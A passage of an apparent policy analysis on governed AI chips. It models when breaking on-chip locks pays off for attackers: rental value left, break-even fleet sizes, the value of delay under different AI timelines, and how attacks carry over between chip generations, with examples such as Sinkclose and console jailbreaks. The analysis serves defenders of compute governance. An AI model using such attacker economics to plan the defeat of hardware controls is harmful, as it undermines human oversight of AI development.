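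Doing that once doesn't take a warehouse of unlocked chips, since $1,000 rents one H100 for about 360 hours at $2.75 an hour. If chip time were the only cost, 100,000 H100s could make more than 6,000 such attempts a day. For an attacker who runs existing models, the main gain from a break is being able to do more work.

### Which aims a late break can defeat

Limiting a rival's lead depends on relative computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. On those figures, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and unlocking another 100,000 H100s would have added 5 percent. If China's share stays the same and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, unlocking the same fleet three years later would add only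 0.3 percent, so the delay would remove most of the harm to this aim.

That conclusion depends on the rest of the world continuing to build chips. Governments might also use governed chips to enforce an agreement to stop or slow AI development. If the agreement froze the world's stock of chips, a fleet unlocked after three years would have the same share of that stock as on the first day, apart from chips that had failed. If the agreement slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, the fleet would keep 30 percent of its original share after three years, instead of 6.4 percent. Mechanisms that enforce a pause therefore need to last longer than those that preserve a lead in an open race.

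The same fleet could be more dangerous if the concern is a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, because the attacker then needs only to reach a fixed level of capability, however far ahead everyone else is. In the 90-day example, three years of better methods make the unlocked fleet 27 times as effective as it was when new. The delay does not make the fleet harmless, but it still helps if defenders use the time to repair software, stockpile vaccines or improve screening.

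A legal limit on training compute weakens in the same way. Suppose a rule requires a licence for any training run above a fixed number of operations, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer just under the limit can match a model that once needed 27 times the limit. A regulator that wants to block the capability has to keep lowering the limit, and the chips have to be able to enforce each new limit.

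Sometimes a dangerous capability will already have spread by the time the break is ready. If anyone can download a model that has it and run it on ordinary hardware, unlocking the governed chips only lets the attacker run more copies. The break does more harm if the dangerous models are still closed and the attacker would have to train one, or if the danger comes from running many copies at once.

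### Very capable AI and the value of delay

Some forecasters expect AI to become far more capable within the life of chips now on sale. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

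Their most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. The forecast had changed a lot in three months. In August, even the author who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace the researchers before 2029.

Others expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a November round-up of forecasts, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics, so a much later date, such as 2040, is worth testing.

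Suppose Nvidia releases a governed chip at the start of 2027 and an attacker begins work that day. The table uses the fast, middle and slow development times estimated earlier to show how much of the period before very capable AI the mechanism would cover.

| Very capable AI arrives | Break takes 6 months | Break takes 2 years | Break takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
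| End of 2030 | 13% | 50% | 100% |
| End of 2040 | 4% | 14% | 36% |

If the crucial year is 2027, a mechanism that takes attackers two years to break is as good as one that takes five, at least until very capable AI arrives. A regulator who believes this should prefer a modest mechanism that ships now to an excellent one that ships in 2029. If the crucial year is 2040, the excellent one looks better, and delaying attackers by two years on a single chip generation achieves little unless they also struggle with later generations.

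Short timelines also limit how much governed chips can help. Hardware off-switches and on-chip meters still need development, and millions of chips without them are already in data centres that will be running in 2027. Each month of delay may be more valuable if very capable AI is close, but the delay would affect only a small part of the world's computing power.

The percentages count every month equally, though the last months before very capable AI are probably the most important. If such AI arrives at the end of 2030, an attacker who takes two years to break the chips can use them freely for the final two. By the end of 2030, the first chips of that generation will be four years old, around the usual end of a frontier lifespan, so they will be of little use for training a leading model, though they could still run one.

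An attacker might steal such a model. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Owners of old chips could then run copies of a frontier model without training it, and each chip they unlocked would increase the amount of research those copies could do. In that case the frontier lifespan would understate how long the chips matter.

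Faster research would also increase what an old fleet can train. If METR's doubled pace applied to training methods everywhere, the yearly improvement would be ninefold instead of threefold, or 729-fold over three years. The old fleet could then complete the 90-day run in about three hours. This is an extreme case, because METR's estimate covers one company's overall progress and outsiders may not learn the methods. But a regulator who expects very rapid progress cannot assume that a three-year delay makes a large fleet safe to unlock.

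## Calculating the value left when the attack is ready

An attacker who wants to make money from unlocked chips can estimate in advance what a late break would bring in. The estimate also helps with attackers who have other aims, because it shows how much more than the market rate an hour of computing would have to be worth to them. It adds up what the chips can still earn after the break is ready:

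Value left = chips still running × sum over the remaining years of [(hourly rent − running cost) × hours used in the year ÷ (1 + discount rate)^n]

Here n is the number of years between the ready date and the year in question. The remaining value share is this sum divided by the same sum for the chip's whole life, with both sums undiscounted.

### Where the terms come from

The number of chips is the attacker's stock minus the chips that have failed and those the break doesn't cover. Failures usually make little difference. Even at 3 percent a year, the top of the range for Delta's H100s, 91 percent of the stock would survive three years of use. Coverage can matter much more. Petrie recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only one batch. If an attacker had 100,000 chips from ten equal batches and one stolen key, the number of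 chips would be 10,000.

Rent is the hardest term to estimate. The one-year H100 rents of $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026 come from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most renting takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, so list prices miss most of the market. They also lag behind it, because providers change their on-demand prices only occasionally. SemiAnalysis instead surveys more than 100 market participants every month, takes the middle half of the prices they report and checks it against real transactions. The firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with contract surveys.

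Zeoli's figure of $0.40 an hour is good enough for the running cost. Zeoli assumes a chip on the rental market is used for 6,132 hours a year, or 70 percent of the total, but an attacker with a long queue of its own work could use a chip for closer to the full 8,760.

The sum ends when the chip's rent falls to its running cost. The owner would then switch the chip off, so later years count as zero rather than as losses.

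The discount rate accounts for money being worth less the later it is earned, and interest rates on loans secured by GPUs give a rough idea of how high it should be. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* reports that CoreWeave can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate if one of the biggest cloud companies is renting the chips, and at 4.5 to 5.5 points above it if the customer is weaker. With a benchmark of 4 percent, CoreWeave would pay between 6.25 and 9.5 percent. A clandestine project would have to promise its backers a far higher return, because they would have little hope of seizing smuggled chips through the courts.

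### One H100, year by year

Zeoli worked out the yearly cash from an H100 that its owner bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including a share of the server, network and storage. The first three years use the spot rents of the time. The last three assume the one-year contract rent of $2.35:

($2.35 − $0.40) × 6,132 hours = about $12,000 a year

The average rents in the table follow from Zeoli's cash figures.

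| Year of use | Average rent per hour | Cash earned in the year | Cash still to come at the end of the year | Remaining value share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.70 | $32,500 | $68,500 | 68% |
| 2 | $3.30 | $17,800 | $50,700 | 50% |
| 3 | $2.80 | $14,700 | $36,000 | 36% |
| 4 | $2.35 | $12,000 | $24,000 | 24% |
| 5 | $2.35 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 12% |
| 6 | $2.35 | $12,000 | $0 | 0% |

The chip earns about $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two. If an attacker bought the same chip locked and broke the lock after three years, the chip would earn $36,000 in the remaining three years.

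Zeoli's switch from spot to contract rents in the fourth year slightly understates earnings in the later years, because spot prices are usually higher. At the September 2026 spot price of $2.75, the chip would earn $14,400 a year, leaving $43,200 after three years, or 40 percent. But Zeoli overstates earnings by charging running costs only for rented hours, although the fee for data-centre space is due for idle hours too. Charging $0.40 for every hour of the year would cut the $36,000 to about $32,700.

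The shares also depend heavily on the high rents of 2023. If the first year had been no better than the second, the chip would have earned $86,300 in total, and the share left after three years would have been 42 percent instead of 36. The attacker would have collected $36,000 either way. A remaining value share depends as much on what the chip earned before the attack was ready as on what it earns afterward, so it's a mistake to apply the H100's shares to a chip released in a calmer market.

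Long contracts can also flatten the curve. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts in 2026 at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. An owner who receives the same rent each year for six years still has half the total rent left to collect after three years.

### How book value compares

Zeoli notes that straight-line depreciation on this chip is $6,667 every year, which is 21 percent of the cash it earns in its first year and 56 percent in its sixth. An older accounting method, sum-of-the-years'-digits, fits these falling earnings better, though Zeoli says nobody in the industry uses it. It adds up the numbers of the years (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21), then charges 6/21 of the price in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on.

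| Break ready after | Remaining value share | Straight-line book value, six years | Straight-line book value, three years | Sum-of-the-years'-digits, six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68% | 83% | 67% | 71% |
| 2 years | 50% | 67% | 33% | 48% |
| 3 years | 36% | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| 4 years | 24% | 33% | 0% | 14% |
| 5 years | 12% | 17% | 0% | 5% |

The six-year schedule overstates the attacker's share by 15 percentage points at one year and 14 at three. The three-year schedule happens to be correct at one year but is badly wrong after that.

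The comparison is different in dollars, because book values are percentages of the $40,000 price while the remaining value share is a percentage of $101,000 in earnings. After three years, the six-year schedule gives a book value of $20,000, but the chip still has $36,000 to earn. Using the book value percentage would therefore overestimate the attacker's gain, while using the book value in dollars would underestimate it by almost half.

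### How much the answer depends on rent

The $36,000 is based on the forecast that rent will stay at $2.35 for three years. If Zeoli had assumed that rent would stay at its October 2025 contract level, the chip would have earned about $8,000 a year in its last three years, for a total of $24,000. That rent is 28 percent lower, but the value falls by a third because the running cost stays the same.

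More recent figures point the other way. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of H100 rental transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported a rental price of $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn in September, up 22 percent in a month.

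| Rent in years four to six | Where the rent comes from | Value left per chip after three years |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $24,000 |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $36,000 |
| $2.74 | Transactions, mid-October 2026 | $43,000 |
| $3.28 | Ornn, September 2026 | $53,000 |
| $3.53 | Advertised prices, mid-October 2026 | $58,000 |

The last two rows are probably too high for a three-year forecast. The advertised median comes from only 36 listings, and it's possible that nobody paid those prices. Ornn's figure moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days, so it could have been quite different a few weeks earlier. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100's rental price was still rising in the week to 28 November. A range of $24,000 to $43,000 seems reasonable for an H100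 after three years, and it should be wider for longer forecasts.

Resale prices offer a check on this estimate, since nobody should pay more for a used chip than it can still earn. At a discount rate of 10 percent, three yearly payments of $12,000 are worth about $30,000 on the date the attack is ready. If used H100s regularly sold for much less, that would suggest buyers expect lower rents or worry about faults. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises buyers to consider warranty terms and running history as well as price, and a tampered chip would compare poorly on warranty and history.

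Barkr (2026) tracks used GPU prices for a constant mix of models. Its index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, so the same models were priced 18 percent higher despite being 20 months older. Some of those prices may be asking prices rather than sale prices, because Barkr draws partly on public listings. Still, the index is consistent with the recovery in rents, but not with any depreciation schedule in which a chip loses value every year.

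### How many chips an attack needs to pay for itself

Whether $36,000 per chip justifies an attack depends on the size of the attacker's stock:

Break-even stock = cost of the attack ÷ value left per chip

If Petrie's clandestine project spends its whole $1 billion on the attack and already owns the chips, it needs the following stock to get its money back:

| Break ready after | Value left per chip | Break-even stock |
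|---|---|---|
| At purchase | $101,000 | 9,900 chips |
| 1 year | $68,500 | 14,600 chips |
| 2 years | $50,700 | 19,700 chips |
| 3 years | $36,000 | 27,800 chips |
| 4 years | $24,000 | 41,700 chips |
| 5 years | $12,000 | 83,300 chips |

Petrie's security goal is to stop anyone from unlocking more than 10,000 chips without permission, which is close to the number an attacker must own to break even if the attack works on the first day. A three-year delay nearly triples that number, and a five-year delay raises it from 9,900 to 83,300. Smuggling that many chips unnoticed is much harder, so the delay may protect against a private attacker more by increasing the number of chips needed than by reducing the money the attack can make.

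The table's assumptions favour the attacker in several ways. If the project spends its budget in three equal yearly instalments and then collects $12,000 per chip in each of the next three years, each instalment is recovered three years after it is spent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the break-even stock rises from 27,800 chips to 37,000. At 25 percent, which may be closer to what secret backers would demand, it rises to about 54,000. If there were a 50 percent chance that the attack never worked, any of these numbers would double.

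If the work on each chip costs $2,800, the top price that one Chinese repair firm charged to fix an AI chip, the gain from a three-year attack falls to $33,200 per chip, and the number of chips needed to break even, without discounting, rises to 30,100. An attacker who has not yet bought the chips must subtract their price. If locked chips cost $20,000 each, unlocking them after three years gains only $16,000 per chip, before the cost of the work, and the attacker needs 62,500 chips to break even.

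### Chips the attacker bought later

Few attackers would buy their whole stock at once. Suppose an attacker bought half of its H100s in the second half of 2023 and half two years later, and the attack is ready in the second half of 2026. If each chip loses $12,000 of value a year over a six-year life, the older chips have $36,000 left each and the newer ones have $60,000. The average is $48,000, which lowers the break-even stock from 27,800 chips to 20,800.

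Each batch of chips needs its own calculation. Chips bought later have more years of use left when the attack is ready, but they earn the rents of those years. The first table's figure of $68,500 for a one-year-old chip doesn't apply to them, because it includes what the 2023 chip earned between 2024 and 2026, when rents were higher.

An estimator who doesn't know when the chips were bought shouldn't assume that their ages are evenly spread. Zeoli calculates that if a company's stock of GPUs grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent are no more than two years old, compared with 33 percent if the stock stays the same size. These figures cover all generations, whereas a break affects only one, but any generation that sold faster in its later years is also skewed towards younger chips.

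### When unlocking takes years

The figures so far are for chips that all start earning on the day the attack is ready. If the attacker instead unlocks the stock at a steady pace over two years, the average chip starts a year later and loses $12,000 in value. For an attack that is ready after three years, the value left falls from $36,000 to $24,000 per chip, the same as if every chip were unlocked at once a year later.

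That assumes the attacker can choose how long rollout takes by hiring enough people. If the number of chips it can process each month is fixed, owning more chips eventually stops helping. An attacker who unlocks 500 chips a month, which is what the larger Chinese repair firm said it could handle, gets through 18,000 in the three years that remain. The first works for three years and the last for almost no time, so the average is a year and a half:

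18,000 chips × 1.5 years × $12,000 = $324 million

At that pace, a $1 billion project would lose money even if it owned a million locked H100s. To break even, it would have to unlock about 1,540 chips a month from the day the break is ready. A defender who can't do much about development time may therefore still make a private attack unprofitable by slowing the work on each chip.

### Chips that already earn money

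Some owners can already use their chips for permitted work, for instance under the licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe, which limit a single capability such as memory transfers. These owners gain only the difference:

Yearly gain = (rent without restrictions − rent from permitted work) × hours used

Running cost doesn't affect the gain because the owner pays it either way. If permitted work brings in $1.70 an hour and unrestricted work $2.35, breaking the chip adds $0.65 an hour, or about $4,000 a year. After three years, $12,000 is left to gain from each chip instead of $36,000, and the break-even stock is about 83,000 chips.

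The owner has more to gain from an attack if the chip's speed is limited. Suppose the chip runs at half speed and earns half the rent. Removing the limit adds $1.175 an hour, or $7,200 a year, which is 60 percent of the $12,000 gained by unlocking a completely locked chip. The share is more than half because the owner was already paying the full running cost at half speed.

Owners who earn money legally also have something to lose. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid being caught from those who attack openly and don't care who knows. Take an owner of the first sort, whose permitted work would bring in $24,000 per chip over the last three years and who could gain $12,000 by breaking the mechanism. If inspectors caught the owner before the unlocked chips had earned anything and confiscated them, the loss would be the whole $24,000. The expected gain is zero when the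 chance of this happening is one in three:

(2/3 × $12,000) − (1/3 × $24,000) = 0

So an inspection system that catches a third of cheats in time would be enough here, even if it couldn't stop anyone from breaking a chip. A smuggler with no legal income would have much less to fear from it, and a state attacking openly would have nothing to fear.

### Attackers who value an hour above the market rent

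Prices paid under an export ban give some idea of how much buyers value the hardware. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price in China and were selling for up to $82,000, or about $10,000 for each of a server's eight chips. An A100 rented out at $1.25 an hour outside China would take roughly two years to earn that much after running costs, so the buyers must expect either several more years of use or much higher rents.

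Since 21 September 2026, SMM (2026), a Shanghai company that publishes market prices, has also measured Chinese rents directly in a daily index. The index is in yuan per hour and covers the H100, the A100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and other chips, all converted into H100 equivalents. An estimator can use it in the formula after subtracting value-added tax, which the price includes but the seller doesn't keep. Because the index combines several chips, it may differ from what an actual H100 earns in China.

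Higher rents raise a chip's value more than proportionally. If an hour is worth $4.70, twice the market rent, a chip with three years left is worth about $79,000 instead of $36,000, and the $1 billion project breaks even with 12,600 chips.

No index shows what an hour is worth to a military programme, but the formula also works backwards. Suppose a state owns 10,000 H100s, spends $1 billion on a break and has it after three years, with three years of use left. It recovers its money if:

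Value of an hour = $1 billion ÷ (10,000 chips × 3 years × 6,132 hours) + $0.40 = $5.84

That $5.84 an hour is two and a half times the contract rent, but only slightly more than the average spot rent of $5.70 in the first year of Zeoli's chip. Companies were prepared to pay that much in 2023 and 2024, so a government that badly wanted a particular model might well pay $5.84. If it ran the chips around the clock, each hour would need to be worth only $4.21 to it. The three-year delay probably stops a private project with 10,000 chips, but it's a weak defence against a state with the same number.

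### Common errors

An H100 can still earn money in its seventh year, so using an accounting life as a cut-off is a mistake, though an easy one to make. Zeoli's six years come close to it. Suppose rent stays at $2.35 in the fourth year and then falls 18 percent a year, as the A100's has on average. The chip would earn $28,600 in years four to six, less than the $36,000 in the simple case, but it would earn another $16,000 after that, until its twelfth year. The value left would then be about $44,600 after three years and $16,000 after six, when both the six-year and the three-year schedules put it at zero.

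Another error is to measure a chip's age from the release of its generation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Counting from launch suits the paper's purpose, which is to estimate how soon chips with built-in mechanisms could displace chips without them. But a chip starts earning only when its owner installs it. Nvidia released the H100 in the third quarter of 2022, so an attack that took three years from release would have been ready in the third quarter of 2025. Zeoli's chip was then about two years old and had $50,700 left, not the $36,000 that counting from release would give.

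Subtracting depreciation from a forecast of falling rent counts obsolescence twice. Hashrate Index calls the rental curve and the depreciation schedule "the same bet viewed twice". Taking $6,667 of depreciation off each $12,000 would reduce the value left after three years from $36,000 to $16,000, even though the purchase price is already spent. The result would also depend on an arbitrary lifespan. In Epoch AI's breakdown of data-centre costs, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. That difference matters to a company deciding whether to build a data centre, but not to someone deciding whether to unlock chips that are already there.

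An estimate can also overstate the value of old chips by counting software improvements twice. A market rent already includes whatever improvements customers can use, so an estimator should not add a bonus for them.

When the ready date is uncertain, using the average date underestimates the value. If an attack is equally likely to take one year or five, the average is three years, which suggests $36,000 per chip. But each chip is worth $68,500 after one year and $12,000 after five, or $40,250 on average. Finishing two years early adds more value than finishing two years late removes, because most of the money comes early. If there is any basis for the probabilities, it is safer to calculate the value for each plausible date and average the results.

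A small share of a chip's lifetime earnings can still be a large amount of money. If a break takes five years, only 12 percent of an H100's lifetime earnings remains. For an owner of 100,000 chips, that is $1.2 billion, which is more than the budget of Petrie's clandestine project. For an owner of a million chips, it is $12 billion.

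## Checking whether an attack carries over to the next generation

The calculation so far treats an attack on one chip generation as a complete project. But an attacker who breaks one generation can often reuse some of the work on the next. The reusable fraction is the *carry-over*:

Next development time = first development time × (1 − carry-over)

A patch destroys only the part of an attacker's work that depended on the patched flaw. In their planned-obsolescence argument, O'Gara and colleagues assume instead that none of the work carries over once designers have patched the old flaws.

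### What an attacker keeps

Suppose the first break takes four years, divided as in this invented example:

| Part of the work | Time on the first generation | Still useful if designers only fix the flaw | Still useful if designers replace the security processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how the security processor works | 18 months | 18 months | None |
| Building tools and test equipment | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
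| Training staff | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Finding a flaw and making the attack reliable | 12 months | None | None |
| Total | 48 months | 36 months | 12 months |

If the designers only fix the flaw, carry-over is 75 percent and the next break takes one year. If they replace the whole security processor, carry-over is 25 percent and the next break takes three years. If they never learn about the flaw and copy it into the next generation, carry-over could be close to 100 percent.

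New secret keys stop an attacker who relied on a stolen key, but they do much less against one who knows how to extract keys, because the same method may extract the new keys too.

Attackers' tools can also improve between generations, and a chip designer can't undo that progress because the tools aren't tied to any one generation. In October 2026, Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, described a new way to remove the software restrictions on a PlayStation 5. It worked on firmware that Sony had released in July, whereas hackers had usually needed months to find a new method and had been limited to older firmware. Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants helped, but notes that only the hackers know. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, reports that someone used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to help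 get past the restrictions on Nintendo's Switch 2, although the result still has limitations.

### The three versions of the mining limiter

Nvidia revised its limit on Ethereum mining twice, so there is a short record of what happened to each new version. The dates come from *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (Tom's Hardware) and *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022).

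| Version | On sale | Best bypass | Time from sale to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 100%, early May 2022 | 15 months |
| 2 | Mid-2021 | 100%, early May 2022 | Up to a year |
| 3 | 2022 | 90%, 19 May 2022 | Less than five months |

Each version lasted less time than the one before. One program defeated the first two versions together, and its developers mostly defeated the third less than two weeks later. This looks like high carry-over, but nobody can calculate a percentage without knowing when the developers started working on the third version.

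Nvidia's revisions partly worked. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that Nvidia updated the limiter after its own driver had unlocked the first version, and the update prevented a full bypass until May 2022. The third version also kept 10 percent of the cards' speed locked, at least at first.

All three versions belonged to the same generation of graphics cards, the RTX 30 series, so they are weak evidence about whether an attack carries over to the next generation. In May 2022 Harmer asked whether mining developers could use what they had learned against the RTX 40 series. They never had to, because Ethereum stopped using graphics cards that September and Nvidia dropped the limiter.

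### A break that did not reach later models

The Xbox One is better evidence that new hardware can stop an old attack. Markus Gaasedelen's 2026 attack works on the 2013 console but, according to KitGuru, not on the later One S and One X or the current Xbox Series consoles.

Someone with a warehouse of the later consoles would therefore have gained nothing on the day the researcher presented the attack. The attack could still help him break those consoles, because he could now read software that Microsoft had kept encrypted, and the later models may share some of it. He might need ten years to break a One S or only a few months, and nobody will know unless he or someone else tries.

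### Flaws that lasted for several generations

Nvidia has carried a security flaw from one generation to the next. MITRE's *CVE-2021-23201*, a November 2021 entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes a weakness in a small internal processor that could let a user with high-level access create code the processor would accept as valid. The flaw affected four successive families of Nvidia GPUs (Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing) and four of the company's Tegra chips, which go into cars, consoles and other devices. The P100 data-centre chip belongs to the Pascal family and the V100 to the Volta family.

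An outside hacker would first have to get that access, but the owner of a governed chip already has it. Nvidia rated the attack highly complex, and the entry does not show that anyone carried it out. Even so, someone who found the flaw in the first of these families would not have had to start again for the next three. The A100's family, Ampere, is not on the list, so the flaw seems to have ended with Turing.

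Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD's processors that became public in August 2024, lasted longer. Engadget's *Researchers discover potentially catastrophic exploit present in AMD chips for decades* reports that the security firm IOActive traced it back to at least 2006 and found it in nearly every AMD chip. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in AMD Chips* (2024) lists the first four generations of EPYC, AMD's server processors, among the affected products. Digital Trends' *Millions of AMD chips are being ignored in major security flaw fix* reports that AMD's data-centre GPUs are affected too.

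AMD released firmware updates that fixed the flaw in several generations at about the same time, though not in some older desktop chips. No new generation had fixed it in the previous 18 years. An owner who wanted to exploit the flaw could decline the update, unless the chip enforced it.

Some flaws can be fixed only in a new generation of chips. Red Hot Cyber describes such a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Tegra X2, a chip from 2016. Nvidia cannot change that code with a software update, but it can correct it in a new chip.

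Differences in design can also stop an attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* describes a start-up flaw that, according to the researcher who found it, affected every Tegra device released until then except the Nintendo Switch, which used different start-up software.

These cases probably make carry-over look more common than it is, because a flaw that survives for 18 years gets wide publicity, while one that engineers unknowingly remove between generations leaves no record. Carry-over can be close to 100 percent, but we can't estimate from these cases how often it is.

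### What Nvidia reuses in its data-centre chips

Nvidia does not yet sell a governed data-centre chip of the kind described here. Its closest equivalent is its confidential computing system, which keeps a customer's data secret from whoever operates the computer and lets a chip prove that it is genuine. Nvidia introduced the system with Hopper, the chip family that includes the H100.

Nvidia leaves the roles of the security processors behind its GPU confidential computing largely undocumented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced the system together from patents, talks, driver code and their own experiments on H100s. They describe the processors as "designed or repurposed" for confidential computing, and found that Nvidia had built new protections on top of older components to keep existing software working. Compatibility therefore gives designers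 a reason to keep parts that attackers may already understand.

Gu and colleagues think Nvidia probably moved the job of proving the chip's identity between processors as the design evolved. In one talk, Nvidia staff said that a unit called the Foundation Security Processor does this job, but the company's patents assign it to a different processor. Each H100 has its own identity key, which Nvidia writes into the silicon during manufacture, so copying one chip's key does not give an attacker the identity of any other, even within the same generation.

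The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how start-up changed between generations. An A100 checks its software in several stages, which the computer's driver has to coordinate. In Hopper (H100) and its successor, Blackwell (B200), the Foundation Security Processor starts from permanent code inside the chip, then begins checking the rest of the software. An attacker who had studied the A100's start-up would have had much to relearn for the H100, but probably far less for the B200.

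A white paper from NVIDIA covers the security of Hopper and Blackwell together, and in August 2025 NVIDIA (2025) published a single confidential-computing software release for both. This is consistent with a shared security design, but it doesn't prove that the two generations contain the same circuits or permanent code, so a flaw in one might be absent from the other.

The change before Hopper was part of a larger replacement. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* summarises a 2025 talk in which Nvidia engineers explained how the company had replaced Falcon, its older internal processor design, with a new one. The new design has stronger protections, including a core program that engineers have mathematically checked for correctness. Nvidia uses it in its GPUs, data-centre products and chips for other devices, and is shipping more than a billion cores.

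The stronger protections should make the first break take longer. But because so many products share the design, attackers can practise on a cheap graphics card before attacking a $30,000 accelerator. If Nvidia built a governance mechanism on the same security processor, attackers could have been studying that processor since the H100 went on sale in 2022, so some of their work would carry over even to the first generation of chips with the mechanism.

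The public evidence suggests low carry-over from the A100 to the H100 and higher carry-over from the H100 to the B200. It is too weak to support a specific percentage for either, so anyone making an estimate should try several.

### A model with several generations

Suppose a company releases a new generation of governed chips every two years, and an attacker starts work on the first generation on its release day and breaks it after four years. That is long but not absurd. Leong (2026), in *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*, reports that a modder broke one of the PlayStation 2's last unbroken security components in September 2026 after four years of work.

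If 75 percent of the work carries over, each later break takes one year. The attacker works through the generations in order and does not start on a generation before its release. The last column uses the shares from Zeoli's H100, on the assumption that every generation's earnings follow the same pattern and that owners install their chips on release day.

| Generation | Released in year | Break ready in year | Age of the oldest chips | Remaining value share |
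|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 years | 24% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 years | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 years | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 year | 68% |

After the fourth break, the attacker has caught up and must wait a year for the fifth generation. From then on, each break comes when the oldest chips are one year old, and the share stays at 68 percent.

If an attack doesn't carry over, the attacker's best plan is to start on the newest generation each time. In year four that is the third generation, which the attacker breaks in year eight, when the oldest chips of that generation are also four years old. The share stays at 24 percent, and the attacker never breaks the second or fourth generation. A second team could attack those generations, but this would double the cost, and their oldest chips would still be four years old when the team broke them.

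An attacker who works through the generations in order catches up only if each later break takes less time than the gap between releases:

Carry-over > 1 − (time between releases ÷ first development time)

If chips are released every two years, an attacker whose first break takes four years needs 50 percent carry-over to keep pace. If the first break takes two years, as in the middle case for a well-funded attacker, the attacker keeps pace without any carry-over and gets 50 percent of each generation's value. With 75 percent carry-over, that attacker's later breaks take six months and the share rises above 80 percent.

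### Yearly releases

At Nvidia's current pace of about one generation a year, the threshold for a four-year first break rises to 75 percent, so the attacker in the example barely keeps up. The breaks are ready in years four, five, six and seven, when the chips they work on are each four years old. The share stays at 24 percent, although the attacker now breaks every generation instead of one in four.

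The attacker could do better by skipping some generations. In year four, the fifth generation has just come out, and the design has changed four times since the first. If each change preserves three quarters of the work that was still useful, 0.75⁴ = 32 percent of the original work applies to the fifth generation. Breaking it then takes 2.7 years and yields about 40 percent, which is better than 24 percent. If 75 percent of the work still applied, the attacker would break it within a year and get 68 percent.

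Yearly releases may also change less each time. If two yearly releases together change as much as one did on the two-year schedule, each preserves about 87 percent of the attacker's work, and later breaks take a little over six months. An attacker who breaks the generations in order then gains more than five months on each one, and breaks the eighth when its oldest chips are nine months old. A faster schedule therefore helps the defender only if the security design also changes faster, not just the chips' names and arithmetic speed.

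### A losing break as an investment

Carry-over also affects whether an attack is worth starting. Suppose the attacker owns 20,000 chips of each generation and spends $250 million a year while working on a break. The first break costs $1 billion and each later one costs $250 million.

| Generation | Cost of the break | Value left in 20,000 chips | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $480 million | −$520 million |
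| 2 | $250 million | $720 million | −$50 million |
| 3 | $250 million | $1,014 million | +$714 million |
| 4 | $250 million | $1,370 million | +$1,834 million |

The attack would lose money on the first generation alone, because 20,000 chips are fewer than half the number needed to break even. Over four generations, however, the same attacker makes $1.8 billion. The first generation's chips would earn about $240 million in the fifth year, nearly enough to pay for the second break.

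An attacker that already owns the chips would make a profit of $1.8 billion before discounting. If it has to buy the locked chips at $20,000 each, the profit falls to about $230 million. Discounting also reduces the profit, because most of the money comes late. For an attacker that already owns the chips, a rate of 10 percent a year cuts it to about $440 million, and a rate of 25 percent turns it into a loss of about $170 million. Carry-over therefore gives a patient state a much stronger reason to start than it gives a criminal group that needs its money back quickly.

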